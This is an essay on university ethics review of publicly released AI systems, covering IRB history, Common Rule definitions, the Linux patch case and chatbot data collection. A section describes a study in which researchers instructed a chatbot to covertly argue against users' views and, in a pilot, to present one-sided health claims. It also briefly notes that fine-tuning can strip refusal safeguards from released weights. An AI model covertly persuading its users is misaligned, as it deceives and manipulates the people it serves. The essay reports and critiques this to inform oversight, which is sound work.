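# How Universities Should Review Public-Facing AI Systems Their Researchers Release

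## What are universities releasing, and where did ethics review come from?

University research groups often let the public use the AI systems they build, such as a chatbot on a lab's website, a trained model that anyone can download, or a program that posts and replies on social media. Researchers in the United States usually need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that their university convenes or hires, before they run a study on people. Outside the US, the equivalent body is usually called a research ethics committee, and "ethics board" is the general term for both.

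An AI release has no such check, because putting a system online is not in itself a study of people. In *ESR*, which describes a review process they set up at Stanford, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) reported that most AI research there goes ahead without IRB review. Ethics boards began in medicine, in response to doctors who had injured or deceived the people they experimented on. Their rules still focus on people enrolled in studies, which users of a released chatbot usually are not.

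### Three forms of release

A release makes an AI system usable by people outside the team that built it. The form of the release mostly determines what a university can do when something goes wrong.

With a hosted demo, the model stays on servers that the researchers run or rent, and the public reaches it through a web page or a programming interface. Anyone with the address can use it unless the team requires a login. Every prompt and answer passes through these servers, so the researchers can log them, spot misuse, add a filter, or limit how much one person may ask. The logs are also a liability, since people type medical histories and other people's names into chatbots. Switching off the servers ends all use of the demo but does not erase the answers users have saved, and some users save many to train their own models.

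Open weights are a trained model's parameters, the numbers set during training, released as a downloadable file. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. The researchers can see a download count and whatever people publish about their own versions, but not the prompts or answers. They can delete the file from the site where they posted it, but not from other people's computers. A licence may forbid certain uses, but that helps only if someone discovers the breach and is willing to sue. A modest amount of further training can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Some teams choose gated access, where users must identify themselves, qualify or accept conditions before they get the file. The team then knows who took a copy but still can't get it back.

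The third form is an agent, a program in which a model decides what to do next and then does it through accounts on a public platform such as a forum, a social network or a code-sharing site. Most of the people it affects never chose to use it, and they may not know it is a machine. Its makers have a full log of what it did and can read the public replies, but they can't see most of the people who read a post without replying, or what those people did afterwards. The makers can easily stop the program, but whether they can undo its effects depends on the platform's owner and on luck, because deleted posts can survive in screenshots and archives, and people may well go on believing what the agent persuaded them of.

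One project can take more than one of these forms. A team might release a demo with its paper and post the weights a week later. Once the weights are posted, the team can't log how people use downloaded copies or shut those copies off. Nearly all useful checks on weights therefore have to happen before release, while checks on a demo can continue after launch.

### Which offices might see a release

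Six university offices may come across an AI release today, each for its own reasons.

| Office | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Ethics board | Whether the project studies people, and if so whether the risks to them are reasonable and their consent sound |
| Legal counsel | Lawsuits the university might face, terms of use, contracts with sponsors, copyright and the licences of any model or data the team built on |
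| Technology transfer | Who owns the software, whether a patent is at stake before public disclosure, which licence to attach |
| IT security | Whether outsiders could break into university systems through the demo, where the logs sit, who holds the passwords |
| Export control | Whether software or know-how is going to a restricted country, person or use; US rules largely exempt what researchers publish openly |
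| Data protection | Personal data in the training set and in users' conversations, the legal basis for holding it, and how long the team keeps it |

These offices review a release only if someone sends it to them, and a doctoral student with an account on a model-sharing site can upload weights in an evening without contacting any of them. Even if all six reviewed a release, they might never ask whether it is likely to hurt the people who use it or anyone else. Counsel's concern with lawsuits overlaps with that question, but many harms never lead to a lawsuit. The ethics board comes closest to asking it, since its members are trained to weigh harm to people. It is also the only one of the six with authority under a federal rule to refuse a project on those grounds.

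### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

In 1946 and 1947, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them physicians, for crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The doctors had held prisoners in freezing water, infected them deliberately and put them in low-pressure chambers until some died. The defence argued in part that no settled international rules on human experiments existed. The judges responded in their August 1947 verdict with ten conditions, now called the Nuremberg Code, for permissible experiments. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. Others require a useful purpose, earlier work on animals, qualified experimenters and the subject's freedom to quit.

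The code does not provide for a review committee. It leaves the duty with the experimenter and makes a tentative exception for dangerous experiments in which the physicians are also subjects. In *Science Is the Thing*, a polemic against overreaching IRBs, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) emphasize that exception because later US rules dropped it.

Doctors in peacetime found the code poorly suited to their work. Its absolute demand for the subject's own consent ruled out research on small children and unconscious patients, and many physicians thought it was meant for Nazis and didn't apply to them. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, wrote its own rules in the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki. The declaration allowed a guardian to consent for someone who could not, and it distinguished research combined with a patient's treatment from research with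 no benefit to the subject. Under the 1975 revision, researchers were to send their plans to an independent committee for comment and guidance. The declaration did not mention approval until the 2000 revision. The association last revised it in 2024.

American practice was moving the same way. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published 22 examples of ethically dubious studies by respectable researchers. That year the US Public Health Service also began to require committee review at the institutions it funded, so review committees existed before the law usually credited with creating them.

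In July 1972 the Associated Press reporter Jean Heller revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had since 1932 observed the course of untreated syphilis in Black men in Macon County, Alabama. About 600 men took part, roughly 400 of them with the disease. The doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and continued to withhold penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. In 1969 a government panel made up largely of physicians reviewed the study and let it continue. This matters for anyone designing a review because people outside the project examined it and saw no reason to stop it.

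Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The act required institutions that wanted Public Health Service research money to have IRBs, and it set up a National Commission to identify the principles the boards should follow. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants to reform the system, dates IRBs from this act, which is reasonable if it means IRBs as a statutory requirement.

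The commission's answer was the Belmont Report. (Dates for it vary between 1978, when the commission finished it, and 1979, when the government published it.) Existing codes were lists of rules, and lists of rules conflict or run out. The commission offered three principles from which a board could reason, and tied each to a practice:

- Respect for persons: treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who can't. In practice this means informed consent, which the Tuskegee doctors had made impossible by lying.
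- Beneficence: avoid harm where possible, and make sure that the expected benefits justify the risks that remain. A board applies this by weighing the two against each other.
- Justice: share out the burdens and benefits of research fairly. This governs who gets picked as a subject. The commission's own example was Tuskegee, where poor rural Black men bore the whole burden of studying a disease that affects everyone.

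Morris and colleagues draw on Schupmann and Moreno, who read the Nuremberg Code as a guide for investigators regulating themselves and the Belmont Report as a response to a public that no longer trusted them to do so. That seems right about Belmont but less so about Nuremberg, since the code came from judges who convicted doctors. The reading also describes AI research reasonably well, because the field still relies mostly on self-regulation.

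The Belmont Report had no legal force, and through the 1980s federal agencies applied their own rules. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had one set, and in 1981 the Food and Drug Administration adopted another, which covers trials of drugs and medical devices regardless of who pays for them. To make the rules more uniform, HHS issued the Common Rule on June 18, 1991, and 15 other agencies adopted an identical text (Federal Register, 2022). Its basic provisions are IRB review, documented informed consent, and a written assurance from each institution that it will comply. The Common Rule also carried forward an instruction to boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results, which seemed a minor limitation when the typical study was a drug trial.

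For some years enforcement was light, and unpaid faculty volunteers did most of the reviewing. In 1996 Nicole Wan, a participant in a University of Rochester study, died of an accidental lidocaine overdose during a bronchoscopy, and in 1999 the 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that the Pennsylvania team had not fully told him of the known risks. According to the Institute for Progress, HHS suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002, including Duke and Johns Hopkins. The inspectors concentrated on paperwork, such as whether a board had documented each step, and universities hired full-time compliance staff in response. The sociologist Sarah Babb, whose book *Regulating Human Research* the institute relies on, argues that boards came to work largely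 to protect their institutions from losing funding. If she is right, handing AI releases to the same offices would produce thorough records but not necessarily better judgment.

Complaints about the burden of ethics review led HHS to revise the Common Rule. HHS said in 2011 that it wanted to cut "burden, delay and ambiguity for investigators", and after years of argument it published the revision on January 19, 2017. The revision required consent forms to begin with the key information, widened the list of low-risk research that escapes most requirements, and ended routine yearly re-review for many low-risk studies. It also moved most studies spanning several institutions to a single board, but it did not address the release of software. Universities asked for more time to prepare but wanted the burden-reducing parts early, and HHS let some of those parts start in July 2018, before general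 compliance in January 2019.

### Who sits on a board, and what it can stop

An IRB has at least five members, including at least one scientist, one nonscientist, and one person with no other tie to the institution. A board reviewing research on prisoners must also include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners. Morris and colleagues note that institutions otherwise have wide latitude in choosing members. No rule requires a member who understands machine learning, though a board may invite outside experts to advise it without a vote.

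The level of scrutiny depends on the risk. Research in listed low-risk categories is exempt and gets at most an administrative check. Studies of minimal risk, such as many interviews and surveys, can get an expedited review by one experienced board member. The full board reviews everything else at a meeting.

The board has strong formal powers. It can approve a study, require changes first, or reject it, and it can suspend or end its approval of work already under way, for instance after unexpected serious harm to subjects. University officials cannot overrule a rejection, though they can block a study the board has approved. Researchers also need the board's permission before they change an approved plan, except to remove an immediate danger. Morris and colleagues complain that this applies however small the change. One of them had to file an amendment at Yale in 2020 because the imaging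 centre had replaced an old scanner. This procedure would poorly suit a research chatbot that its developers adjust every few days.

The HHS regulations require IRB review only for research that the government funds or conducts, a narrower range of work than many researchers suppose. Apart from drug and device trials, universities that also send privately funded studies to their IRBs do so mostly by choice. Morris and colleagues cite a 2006 count of at least 174 institutions that had declined to extend the federal regulations to work without federal money. They see this as evidence of overreach. It also means that a university could set up a review of AI releases under its own policy without waiting for Congress or HHS.

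Institutional review boards (IRBs) vary widely in speed and judgment, even when they review identical plans, according to a review of 52 studies cited by the Institute for Progress. The institute also describes a rare-disease project that waited two and a half years for approval even though it used only stored tissue samples. The institute wants researchers to be able to choose among boards, so it has an incentive to pick bad cases, but the finding about identical plans is hard to dismiss. Two universities with the same rules could easily treat the same chatbot differently.

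A university's board also has a conflict of interest, because its members are largely the university's own employees and it reviews projects that bring the university money and fame. In the Gelsinger case, the lead investigator held a financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the trial, and the university depended on that company for research funding. Independent boards, which belong to no single university, are one response. The institute puts their share of investigational drug research at 25% in 2012 and 48% in 2021. But these boards charge fees, which gives them their own reason to please clients, and the institute's paper barely covers this.

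Ethics committees in other countries vary in what they can compel. Canada's are close to the American model. Under the policy of the three federal research funders, a research ethics board can reject or terminate a study, and institutions that take the funders' money must apply the policy to all their research on people, whoever pays for it. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a medicines trial cannot lawfully start without a favourable ethics opinion. Outside medicine, a British university's committee gets its authority from the university's own rules and the conditions of its funders. In Germany, committees for non-medical research commonly give an opinion because a researcher asks for one, often to satisfy a funder or a journal. Norway's regional committees must approve medical and health research, but its national committee for science and technology, the one nearest to computing,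 only advises, so it could not stop an AI release it had concerns about.

### Computing tries its own principles

Computing had nothing comparable for decades. Bernstein and colleagues observe that, unlike law and medicine, it still has no widely applied professional process of ethical review. The first serious attempt at principles came from network security, where researchers kept facing situations that the writers of the Belmont Report could not have foreseen. In 2009, for example, a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara took control of a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had secretly infected, and held it for ten days. The infected machines kept sending out their owners' passwords and bank details, which now went to the researchers. The owners had not volunteered and did not know that a study existed. This raised the question of whether the team was studying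 human subjects or only computers.

The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored a group of researchers and lawyers to work on such cases, and published the result in 2012 as the Menlo Report. It keeps Belmont's three principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should check that their work is legal, be open about their methods and answer for the consequences. Its larger change is to ask researchers to consider everyone their work might affect, including people who are not its target and whom it reaches only through their machines or data. The report also explains that computing research fits the medical pattern poorly because researchers rarely meet the people affected, combining data from many sources makes risk hard to estimate, and research overlaps with running a live service.

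That last point, written years before the current chatbots, describes a hosted demo almost exactly. On paper, the Menlo Report fits AI releases much better than the Common Rule does. But it is only guidance. No agency turned it into regulation, and no university loses a grant for ignoring it. Many sets of AI principles have appeared since (Bernstein and colleagues cite one review that counted 63), and they have much the same weakness.

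### The US oversight office in 2026

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), a small part of HHS, supervises American IRBs. It approves institutions' assurances, provides guidance and training, and looks into alleged violations. According to HHS, the office asks the institution concerned to investigate itself and report back, then decides whether to act.

OHRP had about 10 staff in spring 2025, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to Steinbrook (2025) in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Its director, Molly Klote, was dismissed after only six months, effective July 18, 2025, according to Defino (2025) in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*. She had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a staff member to study parts of the revised Common Rule. In June 2026,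 the *NIH Vigils Newsletter 6/21/26* (2026), from the advocacy group 27 UNIHTED, still described an office that had lost key leaders and more than half its employees.

The office's own figures are consistent with this. In OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, active compliance cases numbered between 10 and 15 in every quarter from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024. They fell from 10 to 2 over fiscal 2025 and stood at 3 in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. None of those three was a routine check on an institution that nobody had accused. Complaints about human subjects research rose from 25 to 47 over the same five quarters, so better conduct probably doesn't explain the drop in cases. The office is still functioning, and its HHS newsletter for April and May 2026 announced new outlets for its training courses and a shorter assurance form.

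HHS terminated the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections effective March 31, 2025. Since 2003, the committee had brought in outside experts to advise on hard questions, and its recent work included guidance on AI in human subjects research, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). This may be the most important loss for a university deciding how its board should treat an AI project, since the committee was the obvious place to send such a question.

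HHS plans to revise the Common Rule again. The examples in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* are clearer terms, more exemptions for low-risk research and easier approval of trivial changes to a study plan. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage, under a title about exemptions and IRB oversight. In September 2026, *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, a tracker from PRIM&R, a professional body for research ethics, still listed it as an upcoming proposal. Easier approval of small changes would suit software that its makers update constantly. But none of the examples would require boards to review releases they do not already review, and wider exemptions could remove some AI studies from review altogether.

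## When must an ethics board review an AI release?

Under the Common Rule, a project needs an ethics board's review if it is research, involves human subjects, and falls outside a list of exempt categories. An AI release can fail to meet any of these conditions, and most releases probably don't involve human subjects as the rule defines them. Many universities also apply the rule's definitions to privately funded work, so the definitions can matter even for a chatbot that a student pays for out of pocket.

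### What the rule says

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation ...", but it does not define generalizable knowledge. Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College advises each institution to write down its own standard, and says the usual one is whether researchers expect the results to apply beyond the people or place they studied.

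University AI development mostly meets this definition, since labs build models in order to publish what they learn. The release is harder to classify. Putting a finished model online is a service that a lab could provide without learning anything, but under the regulation "some demonstration and service programs may include research activities", so a demo may still involve research. Whether it does depends largely on the lab's purpose. A lab that launches a chatbot to collect conversations for its next paper is doing research from the first day, whereas if it launches the chatbot to show off a model and someone thinks of a paper six months later, the research starts then.

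A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information in one of two ways. In the first, the investigator gets information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then uses or studies it. Interaction includes "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject", and intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. The second requires no contact, only identifiable private information, such as a medical record that the investigator could readily link to a patient.

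So deleting names from chat logs matters less than many researchers suppose. It can keep people from counting as subjects when researchers work from existing private records, but not when researchers obtain the information through contact with them. Even then, users are subjects only if the investigator studies the information, so an engineer who keeps logs only to fix crashes does not make them subjects.

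It is less clear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as communication with the investigator. A web survey counts as interaction even though no human asks the questions, and a chatbot that researchers configure and run looks similar. But chatbot users choose the topics, and the model generates sentences that its makers never saw. Most boards would probably call it interaction once the researchers study what users typed.

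The rule has eight exempt categories, and three of them matter here:

- Surveys, interviews, educational tests and observation of public behaviour, if the study includes no other kind of contact and meets one of several privacy conditions.
- "Benign behavioral interventions", meaning brief, harmless and painless tasks that adults agree to in advance, such as playing an online game. If the researchers mislead people about the study, those people must have agreed beforehand to being misled.
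- Secondary research on identifiable private information that is already public, or that the researcher records without identities and makes no attempt to trace. "Secondary" usually means that someone first collected the information for another purpose.

Exempt research is still human subjects research, even though it usually gets no more than an administrative check.

The word "brief" matters for chatbots. HHS (2017) published advice on it from an outside advisory committee, which the department has since abolished. The committee thought a brief intervention should last between a few minutes and a few hours, all on one day. In one of its examples, a study played music every night for two weeks in the rooms of consenting nursing home patients. The committee judged the music harmless but said the study was not exempt, because two weeks is not brief. The advice was a recommendation, and the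 regulation itself does not specify a number of hours.

### Studies "about" an algorithm

Many AI projects fall outside the rule because of the words "about whom". Bernstein and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford's do not count a project as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour.

This reasoning is defensible. A researcher who asks a hospital administrator how many beds the hospital has gets information from a living person, but the information is about the hospital. Similarly, a lab that asks 5,000 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers may learn only which model is better. However many people use a system, the board may see no human subjects in the study if the paper reports only the system's error rate.

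Questions about a chatbot are rarely separate from questions about its users. A lab could try to use the same logs to estimate how often a model gives wrong medical advice, which is a fact about the model, and how often users believe that advice, which is a fact about people. The researcher chooses which one to describe in the application, and the board mostly rules on that description. A paper's topic is also a poor guide to danger, because the wrong advice reaches the same users whichever estimate the lab reports.

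### The Linux patches

The University of Minnesota produced the best-known ruling of this kind, in a case that involved no AI. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to show that a malicious contributor could hide a security hole in a small, innocent-looking fix to open-source software. In 2020 they used two anonymous Gmail accounts to send such fixes to the maintainers of the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted their paper, later traced five fixes. Three contained bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of those. One was valid and went into Linux. The researchers had sent the fifth from one of the accounts by accident, and it was unrelated to the study.

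The researchers had not asked their board first. In November 2020 they tweeted the paper's abstract, and critics objected that they were experimenting on the maintainers. The conference's chairs asked them to check with Minnesota's IRB, which ruled that the study was not human subjects research. The conference kept the paper, but later said it had been a mistake to ask for IRB review after the fact. In April 2021 an unrelated project by the same group revived the argument, and Linux banned the whole university from contributing. Minnesota's computer science department suspended the research the same day and promised to investigate both the method and its approval process, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021).

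The conference's committee then reviewed the IRB documents and concluded that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. Committee members still disagreed about whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they agreed that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, and that the researchers could have learned as much from a test on a simulated project, with far less risk. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project.

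The ruling looks doubtful under the regulation. A maintainer is a living individual, an emailed patch is communication, and the researchers wanted to see whether reviewers would miss the bug. The best defence of the ruling is that they were studying an organisation's code review process rather than individuals, much as a study might count a hospital's beds. A fuller application might also have led to a different ruling.

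Michael Oakes, then Minnesota's incoming interim head of research, had led IRBs for 20 years. In Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), he called it misguided to apply IRB processes to computer science experiments and said that oversight belonged within the department. He also agreed that the team should have asked Linux for permission. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reported that the foundation wanted future IRB reviews to ensure that people consent to experiments on them. This is reasonable, but a board can't ensure that people consent if it has ruled that they aren't research subjects.

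### Five releases

A lab that hosts a chatbot and keeps no logs is almost certainly not doing human subjects research, because the researchers obtain no information about anyone. But information may be recorded anyway. Web servers record internet addresses by default, a company that supplies the underlying model may keep the prompts, and many demos collect ratings through a thumbs-up button. These records don't make users human subjects until someone studies them, and a paper that reports only the total number of visits probably wouldn't either. If the team plans to compare ratings from different kinds of users, it should ask the board first. The need for review doesn't depend on the chatbot's safety, so a chatbot that encourages users to stop taking their medicines could still need no review.

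If the lab keeps the conversations and analyses them for a paper about what people ask, believe or disclose, this is human subjects research. If the paper is about how well the model answers, many boards would say it isn't. An exemption is plausible in the first case, but harder to find than it looks. The exemptions for surveys and observation of public behaviour don't cover private chats. The secondary research category fits if the lab collected the chats to run the service, but not if it opened the service to get them. The category for benign interventions requires people to agree in advance, although the committee in the HHS document thought it could be enough to make them aware that researchers would collect data while they did a computer task. That category also has a one-day limit, which a user who comes back every evening for a month would exceed. It covers only adults, and the operators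 of an open website rarely know who is typing.

Academic projects have collected such conversations on a large scale. WildChat, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, Cornell and other institutions released in 2024, holds about a million conversations. The team gave the public free access to ChatGPT in return for on-screen consent to collect and share their chats. The researchers removed the personal details they could detect, published IP addresses only in scrambled form, and had the Allen Institute's lawyers review the release. On Chatbot Arena, a site that researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere launched in 2023, users compare answers from two unnamed models and judge which is better. They accept terms that let the team publish their conversations.

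Both projects justified publication by the users' agreement, which is not the same as a board's ruling. A board could fairly easily classify Chatbot Arena as research about algorithms, because the team uses the votes to rank models. WildChat is harder to classify that way because its paper also described what users wanted, which languages they wrote in and how often their messages were toxic. Other labs that download the data have a stronger case for exemption, since publicly available data can qualify for the secondary research exemption. In effect, the team that first publishes a set of chats decides the question for everyone who uses it later and for any third person whose name a user typed.

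Releasing open weights probably also involves no human subjects, because the lab learns nothing about the people who download the file. But a lab that trains on identifiable hospital notes or private messages is using identifiable private information, so that part of the project may need review even if the release does not. The Code of Federal Regulations also covers an investigator who "generates" such information, and it requires agencies to regularly assess which techniques do so and publish a list. A model that can reproduce its training text or guess who wrote an anonymous post would be an obvious candidate for that list. However, once the weights are public, the person who extracts a name is usually someone other than the investigator. If the lab pays people to attack the model before release and studies how they do it, that is a separate study with its own human subjects.

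Researchers are most likely to need a board without realising it when they release an agent that posts on a public forum. If the agent answers someone and the team studies the person's response, the team has communicated with a living person and probably altered that person's surroundings for research purposes. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit users worked this way. The exemption for observing public behaviour doesn't apply, because the agent takes part in what the team observes. The exemption for benign interventions doesn't apply either, because forum users haven't agreed to take part. In a close parallel from the HHS document, a study that changes the timing of a pedestrian signal and films the people crossing would not be exempt unless the pedestrians had agreed in advance. A board could still approve the agent and waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would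 be impracticable otherwise. As in the Minnesota case, the doubtful point is whether the team is studying people. A team that reports only how many of its agent's code changes the maintainers accepted will say that it is studying the agent.

The need for review is much clearer when researchers test a chatbot as a mental health treatment. If they assign people to use it and measure whether their depression improves, as the Dartmouth team did with its chatbot Therabot, the study meets the regulation's definition of a clinical trial. No exemption covers weeks of treatment for people who are ill. The Food and Drug Administration separately defines research, as quoted by Marshall University, as "any experiment that involves a test article and one or more human subjects", so its rules may also apply if the chatbot counts as a medical device. Oversight is less certain once the trial ends. The board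 can require the team to watch for suicidal messages during the study, but if the team later puts the same chatbot online and collects no data, the first of these five cases applies and the board has no authority over the release.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A project can also clearly study people and still get very little review. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change its users' opinions without telling them it was trying to. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The team had built its own assistant, which ran on the commercial models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice and file uploads. Participants who already used another AI could import a document describing their preferences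 and past chats.

For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to do small tasks, such as planning trips, to get them used to the assistant and build their trust in it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group of 1,422, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue briefly against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone), at most once per conversation and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

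The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, that is roughly 1 percentage point compared with 21. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even though the team added an economics news story and suggested topics partway through to create openings for it. People in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely than the controls to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them.

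Participants gave informed consent before the first survey. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, how to get started, and that they might encounter persuasive information. Because the chats could turn to sensitive or harmful matters, the team set up instant alerts for unsafe exchanges and could respond to them. It also had a dashboard that displayed transcripts, which together with the alerts allowed closer supervision than many public demos get.

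Yale and Columbia both ruled the study exempt. The paper's ethics statement doesn't name the category, and it isn't obvious which one fits. The survey exemption covers the questionnaires but not a chatbot that argues with people. The category for benign interventions fits better, but the study lasted eight weeks, four times as long as the nursing home music that the federal committee would not exempt. That category also requires people to agree in advance to being unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it. Whether a warning about persuasive information meets that requirement depends on its wording, which the ethics statement doesn't give. The statement also doesn't mention telling participants afterwards what the assistant had been doing.

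The boards may have had good reasons. They could have treated each one- or two-sentence argument as a separate brief intervention. The funding came from a private funder, Coefficient Giving, and universities that choose to review privately funded work can write more generous exemptions for it. The risk was also probably low, since a sentence or two about basic income is milder than much of what voters saw online before the 2026 midterms.

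The team's July pilot makes this judgement less comfortable. Velez and colleagues assigned all 4,423 enrolled people to one of two versions of the assistant. When social media came up, one version gave a balanced account of its effects on mental health. The other argued that it was beneficial and did not mention harms unless the user raised them, though it was instructed to drop the argument if a user seemed distressed. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Eight weeks later, people who had used it were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, though by the final survey that gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. These effects are small, but the researchers gave a covert, one-sided account of health evidence to people whose trust they had deliberately built up, and a full board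 could usefully have discussed that.

### What the universities' AI forms ask

Several universities have added questions about AI to their IRB paperwork. Since May 2026, the University of Michigan's application has asked whether a study uses AI to interact with participants, analyse research data or produce outputs that inform the study. Applicants also say whether the tool comes from the university, an outside company or their own team, according to the university's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*. The guidance suggests that the study plan cover where the data go, whether the system could identify people from supposedly anonymous data, how its performance might change over time, and who handles its errors. Researchers should tell participants whether the AI is experimental and whether the team will train on their data.

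San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* sets similar requirements. The application must name the technology and its vendors, explain its purpose, and include a data management plan, a statement on bias and fairness, consent form wording, and a plan for monitoring the AI's performance and addressing ethical concerns as they emerge. The university may also restrict or refuse AI that makes high-stakes decisions about participants without meaningful human oversight.

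Northeastern University began piloting a separate form in September 2025. It covers uses from transcribing interviews to offering a chatbot as part of an intervention, and it prompts researchers to explain risks such as bias and made-up answers. The university's *New Form* (2025) states that the form "does not change any expectations related to review". The form is meant to give the board the right information at the first submission.

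Some of these questions would also suit a public release, particularly San Diego State's about a monitoring plan and Michigan's about who handles errors. But all three universities ask them about AI used within a study, to protect its participants. None asks whether the team will later put the system online, who might use it there, or how the team would shut it down. The questions also come in or alongside an IRB application, and a lab that releases a chatbot without studying its users has no reason to fill one out.

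## Which harms does an ethics board leave out?

If an ethics board agrees that a chatbot study involves human subjects, it must find that the team has minimised "risks to subjects" and that the remaining risks are reasonable in view of the benefits before approving the study. These criteria don't mention other people the chatbot might hurt. Under US regulations, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research, even if they can foresee them.

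### The long-range effects clause

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an IRB weighing a study's risks should leave out the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation's only example is an effect on public policy.

The sentence goes back to the National Commission, which wrote the Belmont Report. In recommendations published in the Federal Register (1978), the commission advised boards to leave aside long-range effects, such as how a study might change policy towards "a segment of the population". It added that these effects could still matter to an institution deciding whether it wanted the research done there, and that the IRB could advise on them. The commission therefore expected somebody to consider long-range effects, but it left the decision to the university's leadership.

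The regulation kept only the instruction to boards. The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* reprints the drafts. The department's 1979 proposal omitted the word "long-range", so boards would have had to ignore any effect of applying the knowledge, however soon it came. The final rule of 1981 restored the word and the policy example. A few commenters had called the sentence unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others supported it. HHS (1981) replied that boards should consider only what might result from conducting the research, and not its long-range effects on public policy. Neither this reply nor the commission's original comment included a reason.

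Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, in *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024), describe the rule's purpose as keeping distant risks from blocking useful research. They also suggest a reading that better protects participants, in which a board cannot justify harming them by pointing to possible benefits for society. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paragraph, which requires boards to weigh "the importance of the knowledge" a study may produce. In effect, a board counts the value of that knowledge but not the harm other people could do with it.

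The wording has hardly changed since 1981. According to the eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, it was still in the Justice Department's version of the rule in July 2026. The commission's other idea remains in a weaker form. University officials may reject research that the IRB has approved, and the regulation doesn't limit their reasons.

### What the clause still allows

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, which HHS has since abolished, found nothing in the regulations that prohibits boards from reviewing risks to people outside the study, though people often read the clause as a ban. Its 2022 document, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, is the most thorough correction of that reading. The committee noted that many boards review such risks routinely, and recommended that every board do so when the risk is greater than the ordinary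 risks of daily life. Researchers must already report unexpected problems involving risks "to subjects or others". The committee also pointed out that the government had made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study.

SACHRP separated these risks from long-range effects using a test it called causal proximity, meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. Stigma from the study would harm these families directly, so a board may ask the team to change the design or the way it presents the results. But the board should leave out the possibility that the results lead politicians to force the families into boot-camp programmes, because that harm depends on other people's later decisions.

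A board that used this test could consider much of what a chatbot does. If a demo that forms part of the study gives out a stranger's home address, the harm is immediate. The clause is also about applying knowledge, whereas a released chatbot is a working product that can give bad advice on its first day, before anyone has applied the study's findings. But the committee's examples, which include vaccine trials and recycled wastewater in dormitories, don't include AI, and its advice was never binding, so a board breaks no rule if it considers only the study's own subjects when it approves a project.

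### Harms a board can pass over

The most obvious omission is harm to people who use the system without enrolling in the study. For example, a law school lab might recruit 60 tenants to test a chatbot that explains eviction notices, and the board might require a lawyer to check the answers those tenants get. If the lab also leaves the chatbot on an open web page, it could tell another tenant that she has thirty days to respond when she has five. The lawyer would never see that answer, because consent, monitoring and stopping rules normally cover only the people enrolled.

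SACHRP had taken a broader view in 2016 for cluster randomised trials, in which researchers assign whole groups, such as clinics or villages, to a treatment. It recommended counting everyone exposed to the treatment as a subject, even if the researchers collect no data from them. By that reasoning, the tenant might also be a subject if the open page were part of the experiment. But the Common Rule's definition of a subject requires the investigator to obtain information about the person, so a board could easily disagree.

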